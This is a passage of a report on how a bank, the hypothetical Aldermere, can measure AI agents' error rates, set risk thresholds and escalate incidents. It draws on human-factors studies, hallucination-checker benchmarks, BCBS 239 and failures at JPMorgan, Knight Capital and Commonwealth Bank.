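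Users of the AI review service voted on 2.5% of the 27,587 comments they saw, and voted down 1.0%. The downvotes don't show what share of errors users report, because nobody knows how many of the comments were wrong. People who give ratings are also not typical users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Anthropic's Claude, notes that raters choose to take part and may be more likely to rate answers that were notably good or bad. A bank's reports will probably over-represent obvious errors in the same way.

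### How often people notice errors

The 30% noticing rate is harder to check. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed studies of people using AI to complete a task and found that nearly all measured whether people relied on the answers, but few directly measured whether people doubted or checked them. Studies of customers using an organisation's own AI advisor in real settings were rare. The best available substitute is how often people in experiments reject wrong advice.

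People usually accept wrong advice from an AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, participants overrode wrong advice in 44% of cases with one interface and 35% with another. Richer interfaces made people follow the AI more often but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. About two-thirds of all overrides rejected correct advice, so a bank shouldn't count every override as an error by the agent.

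Shaw and Nave, at the Wharton School, gave people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot that was set up to give some wrong answers. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, participants in one experiment who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that when the chatbot was wrong, people's accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than that of people without AI. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

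People may not learn to distrust a bad assistant just by using it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five questions with an AI assistant. An assistant that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time when they never learned the right answers, and 21% of the time when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. The questions were deliberately difficult puzzles, so a contact-centre employee who knows the fee schedule might do much better. But that employee, too, often doesn't learn which answers were wrong.

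Expertise only partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

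A noticing rate of 30% is in line with these results, but it is still a guess. The experiments used reasoning puzzles, simulated advice and medical images, and most participants had less at stake than someone handling a customer's money. Stakes affect how people use AI advice. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could see AI advice almost stopped admitting that they didn't know, although the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy made them seek the advice less and answer more accurately.

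A general warning that AI makes mistakes probably won't do much to raise the share of errors that staff notice. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. Aldermere can write those descriptions from its own error codes, for example "this agent often misquotes fees on joint accounts". It should also show staff the confirmed errors they missed, since feedback helped participants in the Wharton experiments and in those by Jones and colleagues.

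Some people check results only when something looks odd. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least sometimes, but 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious. Someone who relies on suspicion would probably miss a plausible error, such as an incorrect overdraft fee of $15.

### Reviewing a random sample

The bank can estimate the error rate without relying on users to notice errors by having experts check a random sample of answers. Suppose they check 400 of the month's 100,000 answers and find eight errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 3.9%, so the agents probably gave between 1,000 and 3,900 wrong answers that month.

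The interval is wide enough to hide a large change. If the experts found 16 errors in the next 400 answers, the estimate would double to 4%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. With 1,600 answers and 32 errors, the interval narrows to between 1.4% and 2.8%. But if a proper check of each answer against the sources takes 15 minutes, the larger sample increases the review time from 100 hours to 400.

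Random samples of answers, like random samples of traces, often miss rare errors. A sample of 400 answers with no errors is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.75%. The bank should therefore draw a separate, larger sample from its high-tier agents, and weight the results when it calculates a rate for the whole bank.

The sample has to include every kind of outcome, because reviewers who see only written answers will miss wrong actions and wrongful refusals. Reviewers also need the trace and the original documents, because nobody can find an omission by reading a summary alone.

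Reviewers can defer to the agent too, as the radiologists did to their supposed AI. For at least part of the sample, they should work out the answer from the sources before they see the agent's answer. A second expert should repeat some of the reviews independently. If the two reviewers often disagree about what counts as an error, the bank needs a clearer definition before it can interpret a change from 2% to 3%.

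### What automated checkers can do

An automated checker is usually another language model that compares each answer with its sources and flags answers the sources don't support. It can check all 100,000 answers, which experts can't. But wrong answers are rare, so many of its flags will be false alarms, as with the misuse classifier described earlier.

Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of correct ones. With 2,000 wrong answers and 98,000 correct ones, it flags 1,600 wrong answers and 4,900 correct ones. Only about a quarter of its 6,500 flags are right, and it misses 400 wrong answers.

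Published results often look better because researchers test checkers on sets with far more errors. Cho and colleagues built their test from Korean financial dialogues and planted a hallucination in half of them. The table converts the results for two of the models they tested to a 2% error rate and adds the invented checker for comparison.

| Checker | Errors caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged | Flags that are right when half the answers are wrong | Flags that are right when 2% are wrong |
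|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 5% | 94% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86% | 42% | 67% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 9% | 85% | 10% |

At a 2% error rate, 96% of Llama's flags would be false alarms. Both models are now old, and current ones may well do better. Cho and colleagues also found that a small model they trained on similar dialogues could match or beat the leading models they tested, so a bank with enough examples could consider training its own checker.

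More recently, *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested a checker on answers about US companies' regulatory filings. The checker classified 80.2% of the answers correctly, but flagging every answer would have scored 89%, because about nine in ten were hallucinated. It missed about 22% of the hallucinations overall, including 5.3% of those about regulation, 38.2% of reasoning errors and 46.8% of those in the style of the original benchmark. It was also worse at catching answers that strayed far from the correct one than at catching small edits.

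Chen and colleagues then wrote a better prompt, which raised accuracy to 95.6%. But the checker compares each answer with the question, the source and the correct answer. A bank doesn't have the correct answer when its agent replies to a customer, so it shouldn't expect that accuracy in live use. The checker also named the right type of hallucination only 56% of the time, so people should still assign the error codes.

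Before relying on a checker, a bank should compare the checker's judgements with those of its own experts. In *FinGround* (2026), three financial experts labelled 200 examples without seeing the labels from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Their consensus matched GPT-4o's labels in 94.1% of cases. The disagreements involved cautious wording about risks, figures that a company had later restated, and dates that the text only implied. A bank could have a person check answers with those features.

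Letting the software correct the answers it flags is riskier. In *FinGround*, corrections introduced a new error in 4.1% of answers where one claim needed changing, and in 14.3% of answers where three or more did. The second figure comes from few cases, but it makes sense that more changes create more chances for error.

AI judges can also overlook faults that users see. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took answers from real conversations in which users had pointed out a problem. They had models revise each answer with and without the user's comment, then examined the cases where only the revision with the comment fixed the problem. An AI judge preferred the fixed answer in 34% of these cases when a larger model wrote the revisions and in 54% when a smaller model did. The exact figures are uncertain because another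 AI decided which answers were fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human reviewers on the real conversations. In more controlled tests with planted errors, the judge still preferred the fixed answer only 54.6% of the time for the larger model.

### Combining the three sources

User reports are best for discovering faults that nobody thought to look for. Each describes a real case, often with an affected customer, so the bank should investigate every serious one. The random sample gives the error rate for management figures. The checker finds more cases of known kinds of error and helps experts decide what to read first.

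The number of flags is a poor substitute for the sample, because a small mistake about the checker's accuracy can greatly change the estimated error rate. Suppose the invented checker flags 6.5% of answers. If the bank believes that the checker catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, it would estimate an error rate of 2%. But if the checker actually flags 6% of sound answers, the error rate is only about 0.7%.

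The bank can get a better estimate by sampling the answers the checker flagged separately from those it didn't. Suppose experts review a random 200 of the 6,500 flagged answers and a random 400 of the 93,500 unflagged ones. They find 50 errors among the flagged answers and two among the unflagged.

| | Answers | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,500 | 200 | 50 (25%) | 1,625 |
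| Not flagged | 93,500 | 400 | 2 (0.5%) | about 470 |
| Total | 100,000 | 600 | 52 | about 2,100 |

The estimated error rate is 2.1%, and its typical sampling error is about a third smaller than if the experts had reviewed 600 answers chosen at random from the whole month. The experts have also confirmed 52 errors that the bank can fix, compared with about 12 from a simple random sample. They must still review unflagged answers, because otherwise the bank would not learn what the checker misses.

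The bank should record all confirmed errors in one register, using the same codes and noting which source found each error. It can then estimate what share of errors users report. In month one, users report 30 of about 2,000 errors, or 1.5%. In month two, they report 30 of about 4,000, or 0.75%, so the central team can see that the channel is missing more errors even though the number of reports hasn't changed.

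## Turning the data into risk reports and escalation

Aldermere's five business lines could each count the same error differently. When the retail agent quoted an outdated overdraft fee from an old document, 90 customers received the wrong figure and 12 complained. One business line might record that as 90 incidents, another as 12 and a third as one, because there was a single cause. If the central team added up figures counted in such different ways, the total would be meaningless.

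### What BCBS 239 asks for

Banks had a similar problem with loans and trades in the financial crisis that began in 2007, when many couldn't add up their risks across the firm. According to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), banks' data systems were inadequate for managing financial risks broadly. The committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, responded in January 2013 with BCBS 239, a set of principles for how banks gather and report risk data. The principles predate AI agents, but the committee thinks they may be useful for other kinds of data.

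A firm first needs a common set of definitions for its agent data. Aldermere could define an incident as one fault and record the number of affected customers separately. Each definition also needs an owner. At one bank the Basel Committee describes, anyone unsure what a figure means asks its owner, who must also fix any defects in it.

The central team should be able to follow every figure in a report back to the original records. It should therefore collect counts rather than percentages from the business lines. Suppose retail banking has full traces for 49,500 of its 50,000 actions (99%) and the markets division has them for 400 of its 500 (80%). The average of the two percentages is 89.5%, but the bank has full traces for 98.8% of all actions.

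The team should also state what each report leaves out. If markets misses the deadline, the report should cover the other four business lines and list markets as missing. Entering a zero or repeating last month's figure would make the report look complete when it isn't. The team can publish a provisional figure on time and correct it later, as long as it marks the correction.

### How far banks comply

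The latest official assessment of BCBS 239 used data from June 2022, more than six years after banks were expected to comply. Only two of 31 global banks complied fully with every principle, and there was no principle that all 31 fully met. This was an improvement on the previous assessment, in which no bank complied fully.

Average scores for timeliness and for the accuracy of risk reports had fallen since 2019, though stricter supervision may explain part of the drop. Several banks lacked common definitions or couldn't fully trace their data. The Basel Committee blames old and fragmented systems, manual work, and programmes that often lacked funding and board attention. Supervisors mostly responded with letters and demands for independent reviews, and very rarely imposed severe penalties.

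Banks also tended to rate themselves higher than their supervisors did. Some considered themselves fully compliant while still running repair programmes that would take years. The European Central Bank supervises the euro area's largest banks. Its annual review, *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), covered 105 of them and found that structural weaknesses persist in how they combine and report risk data.

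A central team therefore shouldn't assume that the bank's existing reporting systems can handle data on agents. It would do better to start with only the figures it can trace, even if that means reporting eight rather than fifty.

### Who needs which figures

| Reader | How often | What they need to see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as the payments desk | Within minutes | Payments over a limit or without approval, agents stuck in loops, logging failures | Withdraw a permission or stop the agent |
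| Business-line risk officer | Daily for high-tier agents, weekly for others | New error reports, overrides, changed permissions, late fixes | Order a fix, lower a limit, require approvals |
| Central risk function | Monthly | All business lines side by side, coverage, sampled errors, shared suppliers | Challenge a business line, change a tier, suspend an agent |
| Board | Quarterly | Breached limits, serious incidents, trends | Set limits, pay for fixes, refuse a risk |

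The operator can't wait for a daily report. A fault in the fee refund agent described earlier, for example, could cost the bank $25,000 an hour, or $200,000 in an eight-hour day. Stopping the agent after 15 minutes would limit the loss to about $6,000. If nobody noticed until the monthly report, the loss could reach $4.2 million over 21 working days.

All four readers should get their figures from the same records, or the board and the payments desk may argue about whose number is right. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) warns that leaders can't assess risk when a firm monitors its logs, user feedback and business results separately. The schedule applies only to routine reports, and the board should hear about a critical incident the same day.

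### A specimen report

Aldermere's central team might send its risk committee the following page. Most of the November figures come from examples earlier in this report, and the limits are invented.

| Measure | November | October | Limit | Next step and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, all agents | 80% (400 of about 500) | Not estimated | At least 90% | Search suppliers' products; central risk function |
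| Coverage, high tier | 60% (60 of about 100; range 52–71%) | Not estimated | At least 95% | Register, restrict or retire the 20 agents found; heads of business lines |
| High-tier actions fully traced, registered agents only | 98.0% (61,740 of 63,000) | 98.6% | At least 99.5% | Explain the 1,260 gaps; head of agent platforms |
| Sampled error rate | 2.1% (range 1.6–3.4%) | 1.9% (range 1.4–3.2%) | At most 3% | Enlarge the sample; central risk function |
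| Control exceptions | 11: two refunds without approval, nine dormant agents able to pay | 4 | None | Cancel nine credentials and repair the approval check; head of payments |
| Incidents | No critical, one high: 90 customers given a wrong fee, 78 still to contact | None | No critical | Contact the customers; head of retail banking |
| Overdue fixes | 7, one of high severity | 5 | None of high severity | Explain the delay in person; agent's owner |
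| Largest supplier's share of high-tier agents | 90% (54 of 60) | 88% | At most 70% | Propose an alternative; chief technology officer |

The tracing figure looks better than it should because it leaves out the 40 or so high-tier agents missing from the inventory. If those agents are as busy as the others and nobody traces them, the bank has full traces for only about 59% of its high-tier actions (61,740 of 105,000). The figure therefore needs the qualifier "registered agents only".

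The estimated error rate of 2.1% is below the 3% limit, but the range extends above it, so the committee can't be confident that the agents are within the limit. A larger sample would help more than discussing whether 2.1% is really worse than October's 1.9%.

This page includes most of the items in the OCC's optional list for internal reports, which Morrison Foerster summarise. It leaves out material uses, significant changes and the results of assurance work, which would fit on a second page.

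The OCC's list doesn't include coverage, tracing, sampled error rates or late fixes. A bank that built its report from the list alone could describe every known incident correctly and still not tell the committee that 40 high-tier agents might be missing.

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, suggests three other measures: how long a bank takes to restrict an agent after an alarm, how often it restricts an agent that did nothing wrong, and what share of actions pass through a control point able to block them. That share can be lower than the share of actions traced. If all 63,000 high-tier actions left traces but only 50,000 passed through such a point, the bank could see the other 13,000 but not block them. The measures still need testing in real workflows.

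### Setting thresholds

A key risk indicator is a regularly reported measure with a threshold that triggers a response. For some indicators, such as the number of refunds issued without a required approval, the threshold should be zero, because each such refund breaks a control whether it is for $5 or $5,000.

For others, the bank can work backwards from the loss it is willing to accept. Suppose Aldermere will accept at most $10,000 in wrongful payments from one fault in the fee refund agent. If those payments go out at $25,000 an hour, it has 24 minutes to notice the fault and stop the agent. An alert could therefore go off when payments in any ten minutes exceed twice their usual amount.

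Thresholds for rates have to allow for chance. If employees normally override 5% of an agent's outputs and review 1,000 a month, the override rate will reach a threshold of 5.5% in about one month in four even when nothing has changed. It will reach a threshold of 7% in fewer than one month in 100, but that threshold will also miss a real rise to 6% about 90% of the time. The bank can reduce both false alarms and missed rises only by reviewing more outputs.

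The OCC's framework takes a similar approach. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, thresholds and escalation may depend on an agent's potential consequences, its autonomy, how much its results normally vary and how fast it changes. The OCC doesn't require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI (the amount of risk the board will accept). Aldermere can start from its existing limits for payment errors, complaints and operational losses.

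Some measures may give a warning before harm occurs. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues compared an agent population's mix of actions with the mix the bank would expect. In their simulation, this comparison raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that only counted prohibited actions. However, they designed the simulation so that harmless actions shifted first, which favours their measure. The measure would also miss any harm that left the mix unchanged.

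Aldermere could still use the idea with little effort. Its credit card refund agent normally passes 20% of disputes to an employee. If that share fell to 8% while the disputes stayed the same, somebody should find out why, even if no customer had complained.

### Who acts and what stops

| Trigger | Who acts, and how soon | What the bank suspends | Who else hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment without a required approval | Payments desk, within 15 minutes | The agent's permission to pay | Business-line risk officer and central team, same day |
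| An unregistered agent that can move money | Central team, same day | That permission | Head of the business line |
| A high-tier agent's error rate above its limit | Agent's owner, within one working day | Its freedom to act without approval | Central team |
| A high-severity fix ten working days late | Chief risk officer, within two working days | Everything except drafting | Risk committee |
| One supplier above 70% of high-tier agents | Risk committee, at its next meeting | New high-tier agents on that supplier's models | Board |

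Most of these responses remove one permission instead of shutting the agent down. An agent that can no longer pay refunds can still prepare cases for employees, so customers wait less than they would if it were shut down. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a similar sequence, which starts with closer monitoring, then reduces the agent's authority, moves it to an isolated environment and finally shuts it down in a controlled way.

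The operator must be able to stop an agent without asking its owner, who may be asleep or reluctant. Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. For high-tier agents, Aldermere could require the central team to agree that the cause is fixed before a restart.

If nobody acknowledges an alert within, say, ten minutes, it should go to a deputy and then to a senior manager on call. The system should record when each person received the alert, opened it and acted, so that an email left unread for three days isn't counted as a successful escalation.

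### Telling regulators and customers

The deadline for reporting an agent's error usually depends on what the error caused. US banks must tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). The rule concerns computer-security incidents, so it could apply if an agent damaged a payment system, but probably not if the agent quoted the wrong overdraft fee. In the EU, DORA's shorter deadlines for major technology incidents may apply, and firms generally have 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the data protection authority.

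UK firms also have a broader duty to tell the Financial Conduct Authority anything it would reasonably expect to know, which could include wrong advice to thousands of customers even if every system was secure. The bank may also have promised in a contract to notify a client or partner.

These deadlines don't fit a weekly reporting cycle. The US deadline is 36 hours after the bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred. If it does so at 6 p.m. on Friday, the deadline is 6 a.m. on Sunday. Aldermere therefore needs a lawyer on call and a named person who decides whether an incident is reportable, so that the payments desk doesn't have to interpret the law during an emergency. It also needs a record of when that person made the decision.

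The bank should tell customers if they lost money, if their data was exposed, or if they may have relied on a wrong answer. The last group includes the 78 customers who were told the old overdraft fee but didn't complain. The bank shouldn't wait until it knows the full cause before telling them, because some may go overdrawn in the meantime.

### How alerts and averages hide serious events

Suppose Aldermere checks ten measures a day for each of its 400 registered agents, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Staff will get about 40 false alarms a day. If a serious event happens once a week, they will see about 200 false alarms for every real alarm, and they may start to dismiss alerts without reading them.

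The bank can send immediate alerts only for high-tier agents and put the rest in a daily list. It can also wait for two consecutive breaches before sending an alert, which would cut 40 false alarms a day to 0.4 if they were independent. Waiting is reasonable for an override rate but not for a payment to the wrong account, where a single error should trigger an alert. Software should group alerts with a common cause. If a supplier's update affects 54 high-tier agents at once, the operator needs one alert that names the supplier instead of 54 separate alerts.

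Averages can also hide serious events by combining high-tier agents with the others. The 2.1% error rate in the specimen report could mean 2,100 errors spread evenly over 100,000 answers. It could also mean that high-tier agents gave 10,000 answers with a 12% error rate, while the other agents gave 90,000 with a 1% error rate. The committee would probably accept the first case and stop several agents in the second. Aldermere should add a separate row for the high tier as soon as its sample is large enough.

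Composite scores have the same fault as the scorecard for risk tiers. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would keep dangers such as access to payments visible alongside any combined score.

### When every agent passes and the bank still discriminates

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also argue that a bank's agents can discriminate collectively even when each one passes its own checks. They simulated 200 credit-scoring components that assess two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. One group has little borrowing history, so the components' estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain.

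Each component is cautious and lowers an applicant's score when it is unsure:

adjusted score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

A caution setting of 0.3 lowers scores by 0.195 for thin-file applicants, whose uncertainty is 0.65, and by 0.09 for the others, whose uncertainty is 0.30. Doubling the caution setting doubles the difference between the two reductions. In the simulation, the components all adjust their caution in response to the same signal about losses on the bank's loans.

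The local check tests only whether applicants with the same adjusted score get the same decision. Every component passed it every time, yet the gap in approval rates between the two groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. With an added monitor that tracked the gap across all 200 components and restricted some of them whenever it exceeded 5 points, the gap stayed at 5.2.

The simulation has limitations, most of which the paper acknowledges. Its components are simple formulas, not language models, and its monitor has direct access to the gap. It doesn't estimate what the restrictions would cost the business. The 5-point limit is a setting in the simulation, not a legal test. A thin credit file is not in itself a protected characteristic in the US, so a bank would have to check whether the people affected disproportionately belong to a protected group.

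The local check is also weak. Each component marks down thin-file applicants by itself, so comparing approval rates for a single component would probably have revealed the problem. The simulation therefore supports checking outcomes as well as procedures more strongly than it supports combining figures from the whole bank.

A stronger reason to combine the agents' figures is that doing so helps distinguish real disparities from chance. Suppose each of ten lending agents approves 60% of one group and 55% of another, with 200 applicants from each group in a month. Chance could easily produce a 5-point gap in one agent's figures. Across all ten agents, with 2,000 applicants from each group, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 700 months.

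Agents that work in sequence are another reason. Suppose a loan applicant has to pass three agents, and each passes 90% of one group but 82.8% of the other. The second group's pass rate is 92% of the first group's at each agent, but 78% over all three. A common rule of thumb, borrowed from US employment law, treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, so the lending process would fail the test even though each agent would pass it.

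Aldermere should therefore compare approval rates for each agent, for each complete lending process and for the whole bank. It may lack the data to do this well, because US lenders generally can't ask applicants their race outside mortgage lending. They often estimate race from names and addresses, which makes the measured gap in approval rates less certain.

### Making reports comparable

Aldermere can't tell whether its 2.1% error rate is good by comparing it with another bank's, because the other bank's agents may only write drafts. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard document, the Agent Reliability Profile, that would state the conditions under which a particular agent is reliable. It has four parts:

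| Part of the profile | What it states | Aldermere's refund agent, RB-0147 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | How much the agent does alone, from T0 to T4 | T3: handles the whole task but passes some cases to a person |
| Operational design domain | Where it may work | Credit card disputes after an investigation |
| Action classes | What it may and may not do | May refund the card charged; may not waive fees |
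| Control envelope | What contains it | A $200 limit in the payment system, with employee approval above that |

Each part of the profile is a claim that a test could disprove. For example, the claim about autonomy is false if employees approve requests by reflex, and the claim about actions is false if the agent's permissions are wider than the profile states. The profile also sets minimum safety standards, and an agent that fails to meet one can't have a profile, however good its average performance.

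The proposal has three levels of assurance. An asserted profile relies on the bank's existing evidence, a validated profile adds tests in the bank's own systems, and a verified profile requires a qualified outsider to run those tests. Aldermere could then report that, of its 60 registered high-tier agents, 30 had asserted profiles, 12 had validated profiles, three had verified profiles and 15 had none. That would be more useful than saying that "governance is in place" for all 60. A separate benchmark, run under standard conditions, would allow performance comparisons between banks.

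Profiles expire on a fixed date, and a new model, tool or credential can void or narrow them sooner. If one supplier's update affected all 54 high-tier agents that use its models, Aldermere might have to retest every one. For agents built on a shared platform, Hsu and colleagues propose a profile for the platform, which would set an upper limit on what any agent there can do. An agent that exceeded the limit would void the platform's profile and the profiles of all agents that rely on it.

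The proposal is a working draft from September 2026. Its lead author is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency who now works with MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Banks can be compared only if enough of them adopt the same definitions, which could take many years, judging by BCBS 239. The profiles also don't cover fairness. Every agent in Aldermere's lending process could have a verified profile while the process rejected far too many applicants from one group, so the bank would still need to compare approval rates itself.

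## Cases in which weak reporting undermined supervision

A bank with a clear escalation table can still miss a serious problem if the information never reaches the people named in the table. Something similar happened at JPMorgan, Knight Capital, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Meta, though the information got lost at a different point in each.

The four cases are only indirect evidence about AI agents in banks. The failures at JPMorgan and Knight involved ordinary software and began before agents built on language models existed. Commonwealth Bank's voice bot may have been too limited to count as an agent. Meta did use an agent, but it isn't a supervised financial firm, and the public accounts rely on a leaked incident report and a spokesperson's statements. *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) describes a more recent problem in banking,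 but those agents appear to have come from outside the banks.

Cases like these tend to become public when a regulator imposes a penalty, a union objects or somebody leaks a document. A bank that notices a broken log within a week and repairs it leaves no public record. The cases can therefore show how reporting fails, but not how often it fails or how often the same weakness does no harm.

### JPMorgan: orders that never reached the monitoring system

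Banks use trade surveillance software to search orders and trades for signs of market manipulation, such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel to move the price. In September 2020 JPMorgan settled spoofing charges with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. As part of the settlement, the bank told the CFTC that its improved systems monitored trades on more than 40 exchanges.

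Nine months later, while connecting to a new exchange, the bank discovered large gaps in that monitoring. The CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024) describes gaps on at least 30 trading venues, some dating back to 2014 or earlier. On one US exchange, the bank failed to monitor billions of order messages from 2014 to 2021, more than 99% of the total. According to the bank, most of these messages came from three algorithmic trading firms that used its access to the exchange.

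The bank had not configured some of its data feeds to deliver complete data. It checked quarterly whether some of its trading data had arrived in full, but exempted feeds directly from exchanges. Staff assumed these were a "golden source" and didn't need testing.

The OCC's *In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.* focuses more on the list of venues. The OCC found that the bank had gaps in venue coverage and lacked adequate governance over the venues where it traded. A complete list would have solved only part of the problem, because a listed exchange can still have a feed that delivers only 1% of its orders.

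The surveillance system appeared from the centre to be working, because it produced alerts and the bank could count the exchanges it covered. Suppose a bank sends 10 million orders a day to one exchange, and its software normally flags one order in 100,000. The surveillance team would expect 100 alerts a day. If only 1% of the orders reach the software, the team gets one alert, and there appears to be unusually little suspicious trading on that exchange.

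A daily comparison of the number of orders each exchange recorded with the number the software received, in this example 10 million and 100,000, would have exposed the gap. The exchange's total has to arrive by a separate route, because a fault in the feed could otherwise reduce both numbers. Aldermere's comparison of 250 refunds with 244 traces works in the same way. The bank should also check its most trusted sources like this. If staff assume that the language model gateway's log is complete, they may not notice when one platform's calls stop appearing in it.

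In March 2024 the OCC (2024) fined the bank $250 million, and the Federal Reserve (2024) fined its parent company about $98.2 million. In May the CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty but credited $100 million of the earlier fines against it, bringing the total to about $448 million. The OCC also ordered the bank to keep complete inventories of its venues, compare order and trade data automatically, and improve its reporting and second-line oversight. Before adding a venue, the bank had to confirm that the OCC did not object.

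In a February 2024 filing quoted by Banking Dive, JPMorgan said it had nearly finished reviewing the unmonitored data and had found no employee misconduct or harm to clients or the market. This is the bank's own conclusion, though it may well be right. Finding no misconduct or harm would not have been a defence under the CFTC's rule, which treats a failure to supervise diligently as a violation even if nothing else went wrong. The OCC ended its order on 30 March 2026 without explaining why. When Banking Dive reported this in April, there was no sign that the Federal Reserve had ended its own order.

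The bank says it didn't know about the gaps when it told the CFTC about the 40 exchanges. A central risk function could make the same mistake by telling its board that it monitors agents on eight platforms. It should instead report the share of agents' actions on each platform that reaches the monitoring system.

### Knight Capital: 97 emails before the market opened

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a case at Knight Capital, a US broker, in which a warning arrived but nobody was responsible for reading it.

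In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the part of Power Peg that counted filled shares and determined when it should stop, and had not retested Power Peg afterward.

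When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening 89 minutes later, an internal system had sent 97 emails to a group of staff, all naming the router and giving the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had made the messages part of its monitoring.

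That conclusion is reasonable but benefits from hindsight. The SEC's order doesn't give the number of similar emails staff received on a normal day. If hundreds arrived every morning, telling staff to read them more carefully would have achieved little. A better remedy would be software that alerts staff when a recently changed system produces an error it hasn't produced before. It would probably have flagged these emails, because Knight had changed the router within the previous week and had not used Power Peg for nine years.

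Once trading began, senior staff noticed on their monitoring tool that large positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The tool didn't display limits or send alerts, so staff had to remember the limit. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate. The account held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

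Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While the router was still sending orders, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

The most useful report would have compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it, a control that the SEC found was missing. This comparison could have triggered an alert within seconds, even if nobody understood Power Peg. Aldermere could apply the same comparison to its credit card refund agent. If the agent receives 250 disputes in a day and each dispute allows one refund, the 251st refund should trigger an alert and block further payments.

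Knight's list of systems was also incomplete. Its compliance department left a major trading group out of the first written description of the firm's controls. The department didn't add another trading desk until July 2012, although that desk had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October by using test data in live trading. The chief executive signed the annual certification in March 2012 while staff were still adding important systems to the description.

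The SEC found that Knight's first review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering a malfunction in the router. Compiling the list took up time that staff could have spent looking for missing controls, and later reviewers had to correct the document before they could evaluate anything. A central team could likewise spend a year perfecting its agent inventory without considering malfunctions, such as a refund agent paying customers twice.

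Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the fault had cost.

### Commonwealth Bank: fewer calls or more

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The bot reportedly asked callers what they needed and passed them to the right specialist. It had gone live only in June, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, so the bank had at most about eight weeks of data.

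The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that Commonwealth Bank insisted its bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. But staff told their union that calls were rising, that managers were offering overtime, and that team leaders had to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union also claims that the bank refused to be open about call volumes. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the job cuts.

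Both sides' figures could be correct. Suppose staff answered 50,000 calls a week before the launch. If customers then made 55,000 calls a week and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would answer 53,000, which is 3,000 more than before.

Even if the figure is accurate, 2,000 calls a week seems a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. That is about 44 calls per job, or one every 51 minutes of a 38-hour week. The bank may have expected other savings, such as shorter calls, but a reviewer who did this calculation would at least have asked about them.

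The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. According to the union, management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. In October the chairman told shareholders, "We made a mistake" (Michael West Media, *Worker who lost job to chatbot confronts bank bosses*, 2025).

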